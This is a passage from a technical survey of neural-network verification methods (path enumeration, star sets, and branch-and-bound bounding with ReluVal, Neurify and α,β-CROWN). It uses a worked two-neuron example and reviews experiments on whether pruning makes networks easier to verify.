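Building the complete tree is impractical for larger networks. Schlüter and Nolte call exhaustive symbolic execution almost always infeasible, noting that most networks of interest have at least 100 neurons. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) presents a more recent method for converting networks into trees, but the number of activation patterns still grows exponentially.

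A partial TADS allows the exploration to stop early. Each unfinished leaf holds the affine map up to some intermediate layer and a pointer to the next statement of the program. The tool extends a leaf by applying that statement, which either updates the map or adds a fork. An engineer could explore the paths nearest to a suspected failure first. Even if all the finished leaves meet the specification, the unfinished ones may not. A verifier can settle those without exploring them by bounding the outputs they could still produce.

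Schlüter and Nolte do not discuss pruning, but the pointers could reduce the work of exploring a pruned network. A fork depends only on the weights that come before it. If pruning deletes weights only in the second hidden layer, the first layer's forks remain valid, and the exploration can restart from there. If it deletes only weights leading to the output, all the forks stay and only the maps at the leaves change. For example, deleting the weight from neuron 2 to the output turns the three leaves of the original tree into x₁ + x₂, 0 and 0. Finetuning the whole network would usually remove this advantage.

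### The same search on sets

Exact set propagation pushes the entire input region through the network neuron by neuron. If a neuron is unstable over the current set, the method splits the set into an "on" part and an "off" part, and sets the neuron's output to zero in the "off" part. Each set that reaches the end corresponds to one feasible path, so the method is a geometric form of symbolic execution, usually called geometric path enumeration.

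Its speed depends on how the computer stores the sets. Liu and colleagues point out that an affine map takes less work on a star set than on a polytope stored as a list of inequalities. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues) defines a star set by a centre c, a matrix V and a list of linear inequalities P. The set contains all points c + Vα for which α satisfies P. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020), c starts as zero, V as the identity matrix and P as the input region, so α is the network's input. A layer with weights W and biases b changes c to Wc + b and V to WV. A split adds an inequality to P. At the end, P is the path condition, and V and c form the affine map, so a finished star set contains the same information as a leaf of a TADS.

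In the original two-neuron network, α₁ and α₂ stand for x₁ and x₂. The sum α₁ + α₂ ranges from −1 to 2, so neuron 1 splits the rectangle. Where neuron 1 is on, the second sum, α₁ + 0.2·α₂, is never negative, so neuron 2 doesn't split that part. In the other part, the second sum ranges from −0.2 to just under 0.8, so neuron 2 splits it. This gives three star sets, one for each feasible path in the hand calculation.

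Both groups tested their tools on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers replaced a 2 GB lookup table with 45 neural networks that take up 3 MB in total. The networks only approximate the table, so their advice must be checked to see whether it is still safe, much as a pruned network's would be. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLUs and five outputs, which determine the recommended manoeuvre.

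Tran and colleagues found their exact method about 19 times faster on average than Reluplex, an early constraint solver for neural networks. The speedup came mostly from running their method on 90 cores. On a single core, it took 790 seconds to check a property that Reluplex checked in 653. Like the Dortmund list, the sets the method computes can be reused to check several properties over the same input region.

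They can also be used to find every input that breaks a specification. For one ACAS Xu network and a property it violated, 60 of the 421 final sets contained unsafe outputs. Adding the unsafe condition to their inequalities gave every bad input in less than a second. An engineer could use this to judge the damage from pruning. For the pruned two-neuron network, the method would return the violating areas found by hand, with the small square divided into two triangles because two paths cross it. The engineer could then decide whether these inputs matter enough to restore the deleted weight.

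### How 300 ReLUs can be easier than 140

Exact enumeration often works on the ACAS Xu networks, even though they have up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, partly because they have only five inputs. By a standard result in geometry, the 50 neurons of the first layer can divide a five-dimensional space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) combinations of their states. Later layers divide the pieces further, but a property usually concerns only part of the input space.

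Image classifiers don't have this advantage. Tran and colleagues also tried the exact method on digit classifiers with 784 inputs. On the smallest, with 140 neurons, it could prove that the label of one image stayed the same if each pixel changed by up to 0.0058, on a scale adjusted to the data. Larger changes produced too many sets, and the computer ran out of memory. On the other networks, which had 250 to 4,000 neurons, the method reached its one-hour limit. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) extends star sets to convolutional networks, a common design for images, but the number of sets can still double with every value that passes through a ReLU layer.

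Removing a neuron halves this worst-case limit but does not change the number of pixels. Even a small network can have too many feasible paths, as the digit classifiers did.

Bak and colleagues reduced the work for each path but not the number of paths. To find out whether a neuron needs a split, the basic method solves two linear programs, one for the smallest possible sum and one for the largest. Their tool keeps a concrete point from each set. If the sum is positive at that point, the tool only needs to check the smallest value, which saves one of the two programs. The tool also stores a simpler enclosing shape, a zonotope, whose limits it can calculate by plain addition. If the sum has only one sign across the zonotope, the tool needs neither program. This is sound because the zonotope always contains the exact set.

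The search order also mattered. Following one path to the end before starting the next solved about 120 of 180 ACAS Xu problems within ten minutes each, while advancing all paths together solved about 90. The gain came mainly from unsafe networks, since the tool can stop at the first violation. With all the improvements and 12 parallel threads, a laptop solved all 180. On another property, the new tool and the older implementation both explored 338,600 paths, but the new tool took 88 seconds instead of 12,576. In the hardest case, which covered the entire input space, the tool explored hundreds of millions of paths in about 99 minutes before it found a violation.

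*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) adapts the method to compare two networks, which a later section describes.

For some properties, listing paths is unnecessary. One ACAS Xu property requires a certain output to stay below 1,500, and in one of the networks that output never exceeds 1. Path enumeration still goes through every path, however far the outputs are from the limit. Neurify, which approximates the output bounds and refines them only where necessary, was clearly faster on this property. Bak's own tool, nnenum, still uses star sets but now combines them with several levels of approximation, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

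## Bounding the output set instead of listing paths: from ReluVal to α,β-CROWN

Engineers often don't need the exact output set, as with the ACAS Xu network whose output stays far below its limit of 1,500. Bounding methods first calculate rough bounds over the whole input region, then split the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose. ReluVal and Neurify, both from 2018, and the current tool α,β-CROWN work this way, and they accept a pruned ReLU network like any other.

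The two-neuron network is the example for each step. Its specification is −0.9 ≤ y ≤ 0.9. Its exact output range is −0.8 to 0.8 before pruning and −1 to 1 after.

### Plain intervals

The simplest method tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. With x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 1, the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −1 and 2, so neuron 1 outputs between 0 and 2. The sum x₁ + 0.2·x₂ lies between −0.2 and 1.2, so neuron 2 outputs between 0 and 1.2. The output y is neuron 1's output minus neuron 2's, so it lies between 0 − 1.2 = −1.2 and 2 − 0 = 2. In the pruned network, neuron 2 outputs x₁, which is between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2.

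The interval for the original network is twice as wide as the exact range. An output of 2 would require neuron 1 to output 2 and neuron 2 to output 0. But neuron 1 outputs 2 only at the input (1, 1), where neuron 2 outputs 1.2. Interval arithmetic still includes 2 because it treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, call this the dependency problem.

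### A linear relaxation of ReLU

A better bound keeps the formulas in x₁ and x₂ for as long as possible. The obstacle is an unstable neuron, whose output follows two different formulas. Suppose its sum a lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its output h = max(0, a) then satisfies three linear inequalities:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ a
h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

With a on the horizontal axis and h on the vertical, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle's two lower sides are the graph of ReLU between l and u, so any bound that holds for the whole triangle also holds for the neuron.

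To find an upper bound on y, we need the largest possible h₁ and the smallest possible h₂. For neuron 1, l = −1 and u = 2, so h₁ ≤ 2(x₁ + x₂ + 1)/3. For neuron 2 we can use h₂ ≥ x₁ + 0.2·x₂. Together they give

y ≤ 2(x₁ + x₂ + 1)/3 − (x₁ + 0.2·x₂) = (10 − 5·x₁ + 7·x₂)/15

which is largest at the input (0, 1), where it equals 17/15, or about 1.13. In the pruned network h₂ is exactly x₁, and the same calculation gives 4/3, or about 1.33, again at (0, 1).

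Bounding y from below requires a lower bound on h₁ and an upper bound on h₂. Averaging the first two inequalities gives h₁ ≥ 0.5·(x₁ + x₂), and the third gives h₂ ≤ 6(x₁ + 0.2·x₂ + 0.2)/7. The difference h₁ − h₂ is therefore never below −6/7, or about −0.86. This proves the lower limit of −0.9 for the original network, but the upper bound of 1.13 is above the limit of 0.9, so the specification remains unproved.

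Both upper bounds are too high by 1/3. At (0, 1), neuron 1 outputs 1, but the top side of its triangle allows 4/3. Pruning made neuron 2 stable but did not tighten the upper bound, because the error came from neuron 1.

### Splitting only where the bounds are too loose

The remedy is to treat neuron 1's two states separately, which removes its triangle. As the hand check showed, y is at most 0.8 if neuron 1 is on and at most 0 if it is off. The lower bound of −0.86 still holds, so these bounds prove the specification without a split on neuron 2.

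| Method | Original network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| plain intervals | −1.2 to 2 | −1 to 2 |
| linear relaxation | −0.86 to 1.13 | −1 to 1.33 |
| relaxation and a split on neuron 1 | −0.86 to 0.8 | −1 to 1 |
| exact range | −0.8 to 0.8 | −1 to 1 |

This procedure is branch and bound. A verifier bounds the output over the whole region, and if the bound is inconclusive, it splits the region and repeats the process on each part. It stops when every part meets the specification or when it finds a counterexample. The parts form a search tree like the one that symbolic execution produces, except that most branches end early. In a network with 30 unstable neurons, a verifier that needs only five splits on every branch handles 32 cases, compared with up to about a billion paths for symbolic execution.

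Verifiers use two kinds of split, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) calls input splits and neuron splits. An input split cuts the range of one input, for example x₂ at 0. A neuron split fixes the state of one ReLU, as above. ReluVal uses input splits, while Neurify introduced neuron splits to handle networks with many inputs.

### ReluVal and Neurify

ReluVal gives each neuron a symbolic interval, whose lower and upper bounds are formulas in the network's inputs. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small steering network that subtracts one neuron, x + y, from another, 2x + 3y, where x ranges from 4 to 6 and y from 1 to 5. Both neurons are always active. Plain interval arithmetic puts the output between 0 and 22, which is too wide to prove that it stays within a limit of 20. Subtracting the formulas first gives x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16.

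When a neuron is unstable, ReluVal drops its formula and continues with plain numbers. In our original network both neurons are unstable, so ReluVal's first result is −1.2 to 2, no better than plain intervals. It then bisects the input region. Three cuts are enough in exact arithmetic:

| x₁ | x₂ | Computed range of y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
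| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0 | −0.4 to 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −1 to −0.5 | −0.9 to 0.2 |

The last box barely passes. ReluVal rounds every bound outwards so that floating-point errors can't make a result unsound, and a borderline value like −0.9 could require further cuts. It chooses which input to cut by estimating how strongly each one can influence the output and multiplying that estimate by the width of the input's range.

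Wang and colleagues reported that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, but the speedup varied widely between properties. One property took Reluplex about 61 hours and ReluVal 47 seconds, while another took Reluplex 34 hours and ReluVal 33 hours.

Bisection works well with the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but halving the range of one pixel out of 784 hardly changes the output bounds. ReluVal timed out on digit classifiers once the permitted change to each pixel grew. The same group therefore built Neurify, described in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018). Neurify keeps a formula for unstable neurons too, by enclosing each one between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). For our original network, the first pass gives output bounds of −0.86 to 1.16.

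If that doesn't settle the question, Neurify lists the unstable neurons, the only ones that introduce error, and splits the one with the greatest influence on the output into two cases, which it passes to a linear solver. On a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, neuron splitting reduced the number of timeouts at one perturbation size from 58 of 100 images, using the relaxation alone, to 12.

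Neurify was about 20 times faster than ReluVal on average across the ACAS Xu properties. Its speedup over Reluplex ranged from under 10 times to almost 149,000 times, depending on the property. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since Reluplex was an early tool and both it and Neurify have successors.

### The α and β in α,β-CROWN

Neurify's fixed slope is not always the best choice. If we split our original network on neuron 1, Neurify's slope gives an upper bound of 0.97 for the "on" case, so Neurify would have to split neuron 2 as well. The line h₂ ≥ x₁ + 0.2·x₂ gives a bound of 0.8, which finishes the proof.

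α,β-CROWN turns this choice into something the computer can optimise. It builds on CROWN, a method that works backwards from the output and replaces each unstable ReLU with one line above it and one below. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line is h ≥ α·a, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Setting α to 0 for neuron 2 gives an upper bound of 2 on our original network, and setting it to 1 gives 1.13.

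*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adjusts all the α values step by step with gradients, much as training adjusts weights. Every permitted value gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point and the result is still sound. The method also tunes the bounds l and u of neurons in later layers, so it can give tighter bounds than a linear program that takes l and u as fixed.

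The β values add each split's condition to the bound calculation. In the "on" case, neuron 1's sum must be at least zero. Plain CROWN uses the simpler formula for h₁ but still searches the entire rectangle for the worst input. It finds a lower bound of −1 on y at the input (0, −1), which belongs to the "off" case because its sum is −1. To exclude that input, *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) subtracts β·(x₁ + x₂) from the formula for the lower bound, with β at least zero. Wherever neuron 1 is on, the subtracted term is zero or positive, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5, the bound rises from −1 to −0.86. The β values serve the same purpose as the multipliers in the Farkas certificates described earlier.

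In this small case a verifier could simply keep the −0.86 it had before the split. The constraint matters more when a combination of states is impossible. Suppose a tool splits both neurons and reaches "neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off", which no input in the rectangle follows. The formula for y is x₁ + x₂, and plain CROWN reports an upper bound of 2. No neurons are left to split, so the tool is stuck even though the specification holds. This is why Xu and colleagues found that bound propagation with neuron splits is incomplete by itself, and they call a linear solver to rule out such cases. With β = 5 on neuron 2's constraint, the upper bound becomes

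(x₁ + x₂) − 5·(x₁ + 0.2·x₂) = −4·x₁

which is at most 0, and the branch is closed. Wang and colleagues prove that the β version of branch and bound is both sound and complete.

It also avoids solving a linear program for every branch. The remaining work is largely matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors (GPUs). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that one GPU can process tens of thousands of subproblems together. In the 2021 tests on an image classifier, an older method based on linear programs explored about 1,000 branches per property and took 2,368 seconds on average, while the β version explored about 208,000 branches in 118 seconds. Because the β version can explore far more branches, its bounds for each branch need not be better. The two methods ran on different hardware, so the difference in time is not due to the algorithm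 alone.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the tool in first place and describe additions to it, such as cutting planes (extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation) and integer programming for smaller networks.

### Cutting the input region along a slanted plane

Input splits and neuron splits can also be combined. In our example, neuron 1 changes state along the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0. ReluVal can only cut parallel to the axes, so some of its boxes always straddle that diagonal. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, present a tool called DCut that cuts along the diagonal itself. (A hyperplane is the equivalent of a straight line or flat plane in any number of dimensions.)

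Splitting on the sign of a ReLU's input can prove bounds that bisecting the input ranges cannot. For example, a network can compute the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x + ReLU(y − x). The output never exceeds 1, but linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Bisection lowers this bound but never brings it down to 1, because there is always a box at the corner (1, 1) in which either input could be larger. A single cut along y = x is enough to prove the bound of 1, because the output is y on one side and x on the other, and neither exceeds 1.

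DCut proceeds as follows:

1. Compute symbolic bounds for every neuron and choose an unstable one.
2. Use its bounds as cutting planes. For a neuron in a deep layer, the lower and upper formulas usually differ, so there can be three pieces: one where the neuron is certainly on, one where it is certainly off, and a strip between them where it remains undecided.
3. Rotate the coordinates so that the cut becomes parallel to an axis, and use a linear solver to find the limits of each piece.
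4. Bound the output in the new coordinates and again in the old ones, keeping everything learned about the neurons' states.

The fourth step matters in the example because the rotated box is larger than the triangle it has to cover, which leaves the bound in the rotated coordinates at 1.5. But DCut has now established that the neuron is on, so the second pass in the original coordinates lowers the bound to 1.

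On the ACAS Xu networks, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in about 94% of cases. In one case it proved the property with 64 verified subproblems, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal. But it was faster in only about 12% of cases, because each cut requires calls to the linear solver. Hjort and Rezine point out that DCut may never terminate, since a poor choice of neurons can make it keep cutting without making progress.

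*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025), now part of α,β-CROWN, uses the same kind of planes without rotating anything. One version shrinks the input box. If neuron 1 is off in our example, x₁ + x₂ is negative, so x₂ must be negative and half of the rectangle can be discarded. The other version directly tightens the ranges of the neurons. With neuron 1 on, neuron 2's sum can't be negative, so neuron 2 is stable. With neuron 1 off, the highest value of that sum falls from 1.2 to 0.8. These ranges raise the lower bound on y from −0.86 to −0.8, its exact minimum.

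On ACAS Xu, the second version reduced the subproblems from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. On another benchmark, it halved the subproblems but nearly doubled the time, while the simpler box-shrinking version saved about a quarter of the time. As with DCut, a smaller search tree saves time only if the extra work at each branch is small enough.

### What bounding gives up

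The main advantage of bounding over exact path enumeration is speed, and the gain depends on how much room the specification leaves around the network's actual outputs. If the limits in our example were −1.2 and 2, plain intervals would prove the original network safe in a single pass. If they were −0.8 and 0.8, a verifier would need exact bounds. In the worst case, the verifier has to split every unstable neuron, which amounts to enumerating paths.

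In 2021 results for a convolutional digit classifier, bound propagation alone proved that 15.8% of 1,000 images kept their label under small changes to the pixels. Adding splitting, through branch and bound, raised the share to 72.7%. Attacks showed that the share could not exceed 73.2%, so almost all the images that bound propagation left undecided were either proved safe by branch and bound or shown to be unsafe by an attack.

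Bounds give less information than a list of paths. Separate bounds on a network's outputs form a box, which doesn't show how the outputs vary together. Suppose a classifier's score for "7" ranges from 2 to 6 and its score for "1" ranges from 1 to 5, but the first is always one point higher. The ranges overlap, so the box isn't enough to prove that "7" always wins. The usual solution is to add the difference between the scores to the network as a new output and bound that. The difference is always 1, and a tool that keeps the formulas can prove it is positive. But this requires a separate calculation for each rival class, and a new specification may need a new search, whereas a finished list of paths can be reused.

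Branch and bound can also only approximate the full set of violating inputs that exact star sets provide. It does this by continuing to split after it finds the first violation. For one ACAS Xu network, ReluVal divided a range of distances to the other aircraft, from 400 to 10,000, into 262,144 pieces and proved 163,915 of them safe. All the violations lay above about 6,402.

Some tools use both approaches. NNV, a verifier based on star sets, first samples inputs to look for a violation, then tries increasingly precise approximations. It computes exact sets only if these fail and the network is small enough.

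### Telling a false alarm from a real counterexample

A bound that crosses the limit may be a false alarm, so *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a guarantee only when the enclosing set meets the specification. We can test an alarm by running the network. In our example, the relaxation gives upper bounds of 1.13 for the original network and 1.33 for the pruned one, both at the input (0, 1). The original network outputs 0.8 there, so the alarm was false, at least for this input. The pruned network outputs 1, which violates the limit, so no further analysis is needed. Neurify likewise runs the network on the candidates that its linear solver returns. If a candidate is harmless, Neurify splits another neuron and tries again. ReluVal instead tests the midpoint of each box. For the pruned network, the midpoint of the full rectangle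 gives an output of 0, but if ReluVal keeps halving the x₂ interval towards 1, the fourth cut produces a midpoint where x₂ and the output are both 0.9375, which breaks the limit.

The answer stays "unknown" until a candidate passes or fails such a test or further splitting settles the case, and the time limit may expire before either happens.

Because of rounding, two programs can run the same network and get slightly different outputs, which complicates the test when an output is very close to the limit. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted small violations of the constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both counted as correct. Under the stricter 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers run the network themselves in a fixed software environment.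 A counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001 still earns points, but it can't overturn another tool's proof.

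## Does pruning make a network easier to verify? Experiments on digits and Mars images

Deleting neurons usually makes a network easier to verify, because each deleted neuron removes one branch. Deleting individual weights has a weaker and less consistent effect. In experiments on handwritten digits and images of Mars, verifiers sometimes proved more about pruned networks than about unpruned ones. However, part of the gain came from how researchers trained the networks, and finishing verification more often does not show that a network is more robust.

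### Branches, bounds and sparse constraints

Deleting ten unstable neurons divides the maximum number of paths by 1,024, but deleting ten weights may leave every branch in place. Weight pruning can still help indirectly, because it shortens the inequalities a solver must process and narrows the computed ranges of the neurons' sums.

Suppose the inputs to a neuron have intervals of widths d₁, d₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The computed range of the neuron's sum then has the width

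|w₁|·d₁ + |w₂|·d₂ + …

Setting a weight to zero removes a nonnegative term from the width of the range, so the range narrows or stays the same. Lastruccio and colleagues prove that this holds in every layer if the remaining weights don't change. The guarantee no longer holds after finetuning, although the ranges in their finetuned networks still shrank.

A narrower range doesn't always make a neuron stable. In the earlier example of 0.9·x₁ + x₂, deleting the weight 0.9 reduced the width of the range from 2.9 to 2 but made a stable neuron unstable. Narrower computed bounds don't make the outputs safer either. When we deleted the weight 0.2 from the two-neuron network, the width of the plain interval bounds on y fell from 3.2 to 3, while the true range widened from 1.6 to 2.

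The number of unstable neurons therefore matters more than the size of the network. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable. A verifier can also eliminate stable neurons from the verification problem without changing the network. Boyer et al. (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, did this for neurons that are always on. In one version of their method, it cut computing time by more than half but somewhat weakened the bounds.

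Lastruccio and colleagues compared how many branches weight pruning and neuron pruning remove. Their networks have roughly 10,000 to 200,000 parameters and imitate a mathematical function of two inputs. The researchers searched for each network's exact minimum by integer programming, with one on/off variable per ReLU. Removing 80% of the weights eliminated only 13% to 32% of these variables, because a neuron drops out only when it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing weights. Removing 60% of the neurons eliminated 56% to 61%. The largest networks became solvable within two hours only after 80% of their neurons or 99% of their weights were removed. Pruning made the search between ten and ten thousand times faster. These speedups may not carry over to image classifiers, because a function of two inputs is a much easier case than an image with hundreds of pixels.

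### Three verifiers on pruned digit classifiers

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) tested both kinds of pruning on image classifiers for MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in the same format. The smaller network has 112 hidden neurons and 52,896 weights, and the larger has 224 hidden neurons and 110,912 weights.

Their procedure for removing neurons has four steps:

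1. Train the network with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's sum by a learned factor γ, and add a penalty that pushes these factors towards zero.
2. Delete the neurons with the smallest factors.
3. Finetune the network.
4. Merge each normalisation step into the affine map before it, since some verifiers don't accept normalisation layers.

The last step leaves the outputs unchanged. After training, normalisation only multiplies each sum by one fixed number and adds another, so the two steps together still form an affine map. For weight pruning, the group trained the network without the penalty, deleted the smallest weights and then finetuned the network.

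They then ran three verifiers. Marabou is a constraint solver, MIPVerify uses integer programming, and ERAN computes an over-approximation before it calls an integer programming solver. Each had 600 seconds per problem to determine whether changing every pixel by up to 0.1 could alter the label. These are the results for the smaller network on MNIST:

| Version | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Marabou (of 19) | MIPVerify (of 20) | ERAN (of 20) |
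|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unpruned | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% of weights removed | 112 | 15,869 | 98.3% | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| half the neurons removed | 55 | 27,804 | 97.5% | 5 | 15 | 17 |
| three quarters of the neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| penalty only, nothing removed | 112 | 52,896 | 96.1% | 0 | 15 | 20 |

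A verifier solves a problem by finding either a proof or a counterexample. The network pruned to half its neurons has five times as many weights as the network that lost 90% of its weights. MIPVerify and ERAN still solved more problems on the network with half its neurons, but Marabou solved fewer.

The number of neurons left seems to matter more than the share removed. Pruning half of the larger network's hidden neurons left 111, about as many as the smaller network had before pruning, and the three verifiers together solved one of 59 MNIST problems. Pruning 80% left 44, and the verifiers solved 51.

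The last row of the table suggests that pruning isn't the only reason the networks became easier to verify. With the strong training penalty alone and every neuron still in place, ERAN solved all 20 problems and MIPVerify solved 15. Guidotti and colleagues found from the solver's logs that the penalised and the neuron-pruned networks both gave it less than a quarter as many on/off variables as the weight-pruned networks did. The penalty had apparently already disconnected many neurons, which pruning then removed. The penalty also lowered accuracy by about two points before any pruning.

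Sparse networks also caused numerical problems. On some of them, MIPVerify returned an array of invalid numbers, and Marabou stopped immediately and reported that no counterexample existed. Guidotti and colleagues didn't trust these answers and counted them as timeouts. They suspect rounding problems with the sparse matrices, which MIPVerify's developers confirmed for their tool. A user who trusted Marabou's answer would have considered the property proven without a valid proof. A separately checked certificate can catch this kind of error.

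On MNIST, weight pruning sped up verification more than neuron pruning when ERAN used only its over-approximation, which involves no search over neuron states. The time per image on the smaller network fell from 2.12 seconds to 0.23 with 90% of the weights removed, and to 0.40 with 75% of the neurons removed. Guidotti and colleagues conclude that this kind of verification is faster on weight-pruned networks than on neuron-pruned ones. Their MNIST figures support that in all six comparisons, but on Fashion-MNIST the neuron-pruned network was faster to verify in four of six.

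### What a count of proved cases measures

Most later experiments report the share of images for which a verifier proves, within a time limit, that no small change alters the label. An image can fail this test because such a change exists or because time ran out. The reported share is therefore a lower bound on the share of images that are safe, and pruning can raise it without making the network more robust.

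In an extreme example, Xiao and colleagues trained a digit classifier on deliberately disturbed images, a method called adversarial training. With an hour per image, an integer programming verifier proved 19% of the first 100 test images safe. When they also penalized the total size of the weights during training, the verifier proved 82% of the whole test set safe with only two minutes per image. Deleting the remaining small weights raised the share to 89% and cut the average time from 22 to 12 seconds. Accuracy stayed near 99% throughout. As with Guidotti's networks, the penalty helped verification more than the deletion did.

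Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, also measured how often the networks withstood an actual attack. They used Beta-CROWN with a limit of 300 seconds per image on 200 images from CIFAR-10. After each round of pruning, they reset the surviving weights to their initial values and trained again. The table shows their results for magnitude pruning:

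| Network | Accuracy | Correct under attack | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training, unpruned | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
| adversarial training, 3% of weights left | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% |
| certified training, unpruned | 54.1% | – | 43.0% |
| certified training, 13% of weights left | 61.0% | – | 50.1% |

In the first two rows, the proved share rose by 22 points although the pruned network made more mistakes, both on ordinary images and under attack. The proved share is a lower limit on the share of safe images. The share that withstands the attack is an upper limit, because an attack can miss harmful changes. The true share is therefore between 1.5% and 68.6% for the unpruned network and between 23.5% and 55.4% for the pruned one. The pruned network is clearly easier to verify, but it could well be less robust.

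Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the trade-off to stability. As they removed more weights, the share of unstable neurons generally fell, which makes the network easier to verify. But if every neuron were stable, the network would reduce to one affine map, which is too simple to classify photographs well.

The last two rows are better evidence for pruning. Certified training optimises the computed bounds directly, and here both accuracy and the proved share rose by about seven points. The average time per image barely changed, so the gain doesn't come simply from a reduced verification workload. The result still calls for some caution because the group verified the network at many pruning levels and reported the best one.

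They also removed whole channels, which are groups of neurons that work as one unit in an image network. Each time they removed about another 30% of the channels, verification time fell by at least half and memory use fell too. The memory savings matter because their unpruned network was already the largest that fitted on a 24 GB graphics card.

### Digits and Martian frost

A more recent experiment removes one of these difficulties by holding accuracy nearly constant. In *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, Le and Cao (2026) compared networks that classify MNIST digits with networks that detect frost in images of the Martian surface, in a dataset from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. For each dataset, they trained ten copies of a small image classifier, ResNet4, from different random starting points. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy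 on the digits or 84% on the frost images.

They made eight pruned versions of each copy by deleting the smallest 10% to 80% of the weights in the convolutional layers, which hold more than 98% of all the weights. They then finetuned each pruned version back to the same accuracy threshold, which gave 90 networks per dataset. For each network, they ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images with a limit of five minutes per image.

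The MNIST table gives the average number of images proved safe, out of 100, with the standard deviation across the ten networks:

| Weights removed | ε = 0.006 | ε = 0.007 | ε = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.6 ± 22.3 | 54.3 ± 28.9 | 22.3 ± 20.5 |
| 20% | 75.0 ± 19.5 | 41.6 ± 26.8 | 11.8 ± 13.1 |
| 40% | 84.4 ± 13.5 | 59.7 ± 27.1 | 25.1 ± 24.8 |
| 50% | 84.5 ± 13.2 | 54.7 ± 22.8 | 19.7 ± 21.2 |
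| 80% | 51.2 ± 16.8 | 16.6 ± 14.3 | 2.1 ± 4.3 |

The frost networks allowed proofs only for much smaller changes:

| Weights removed | ε = 0.0003 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.0007 | ε = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 77.3 ± 6.0 | 67.5 ± 4.9 | 55.8 ± 6.3 | 39.1 ± 11.8 |
| 40% | 79.8 ± 3.6 | 70.1 ± 4.2 | 55.2 ± 6.9 | 35.6 ± 14.8 |
| 70% | 82.1 ± 2.1 | 70.9 ± 2.7 | 56.8 ± 2.3 | 39.1 ± 8.5 |
| 80% | 81.4 ± 4.2 | 71.1 ± 5.4 | 56.6 ± 6.4 | 37.9 ± 9.7 |

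Le and Cao conclude that the best pruning level is 40–50% for the digits and 70–80% for the frost images, and they suggest that fewer connections simplify the solver's search.

The MNIST results don't establish which pruning level is best. At ε = 0.006, the verifier proved 2.9 more images safe on average for networks with half their weights than for unpruned ones, but individual networks differ so much that the standard error of this gap is about 8. Removing 20% of the weights looks harmful and removing 40% looks slightly helpful, but chance could produce this pattern. Comparing each pruned network with its own unpruned parent might reveal a smaller effect that the averages can't show. The harm from heavy pruning is much clearer. With 80% of the weights removed, the verifier proved 30 fewer images safe, with a standard error of about 9.

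The strongest evidence that pruning helps on the frost images is the gain of 4.8 images at ε = 0.0003 with 70% of the weights removed. With a standard error of about 2, this gain would be fairly convincing on its own, but it is one of 48 comparisons (eight levels of pruning at six values of ε), and a few gaps this large could arise by chance. The advantage also fades as ε grows. The unpruned networks had the highest average at ε = 0.0008 and tied for the highest at 0.0009. It is safer to conclude that the frost networks, unlike the digit networks, could lose 80% of their weights with little effect on verification.

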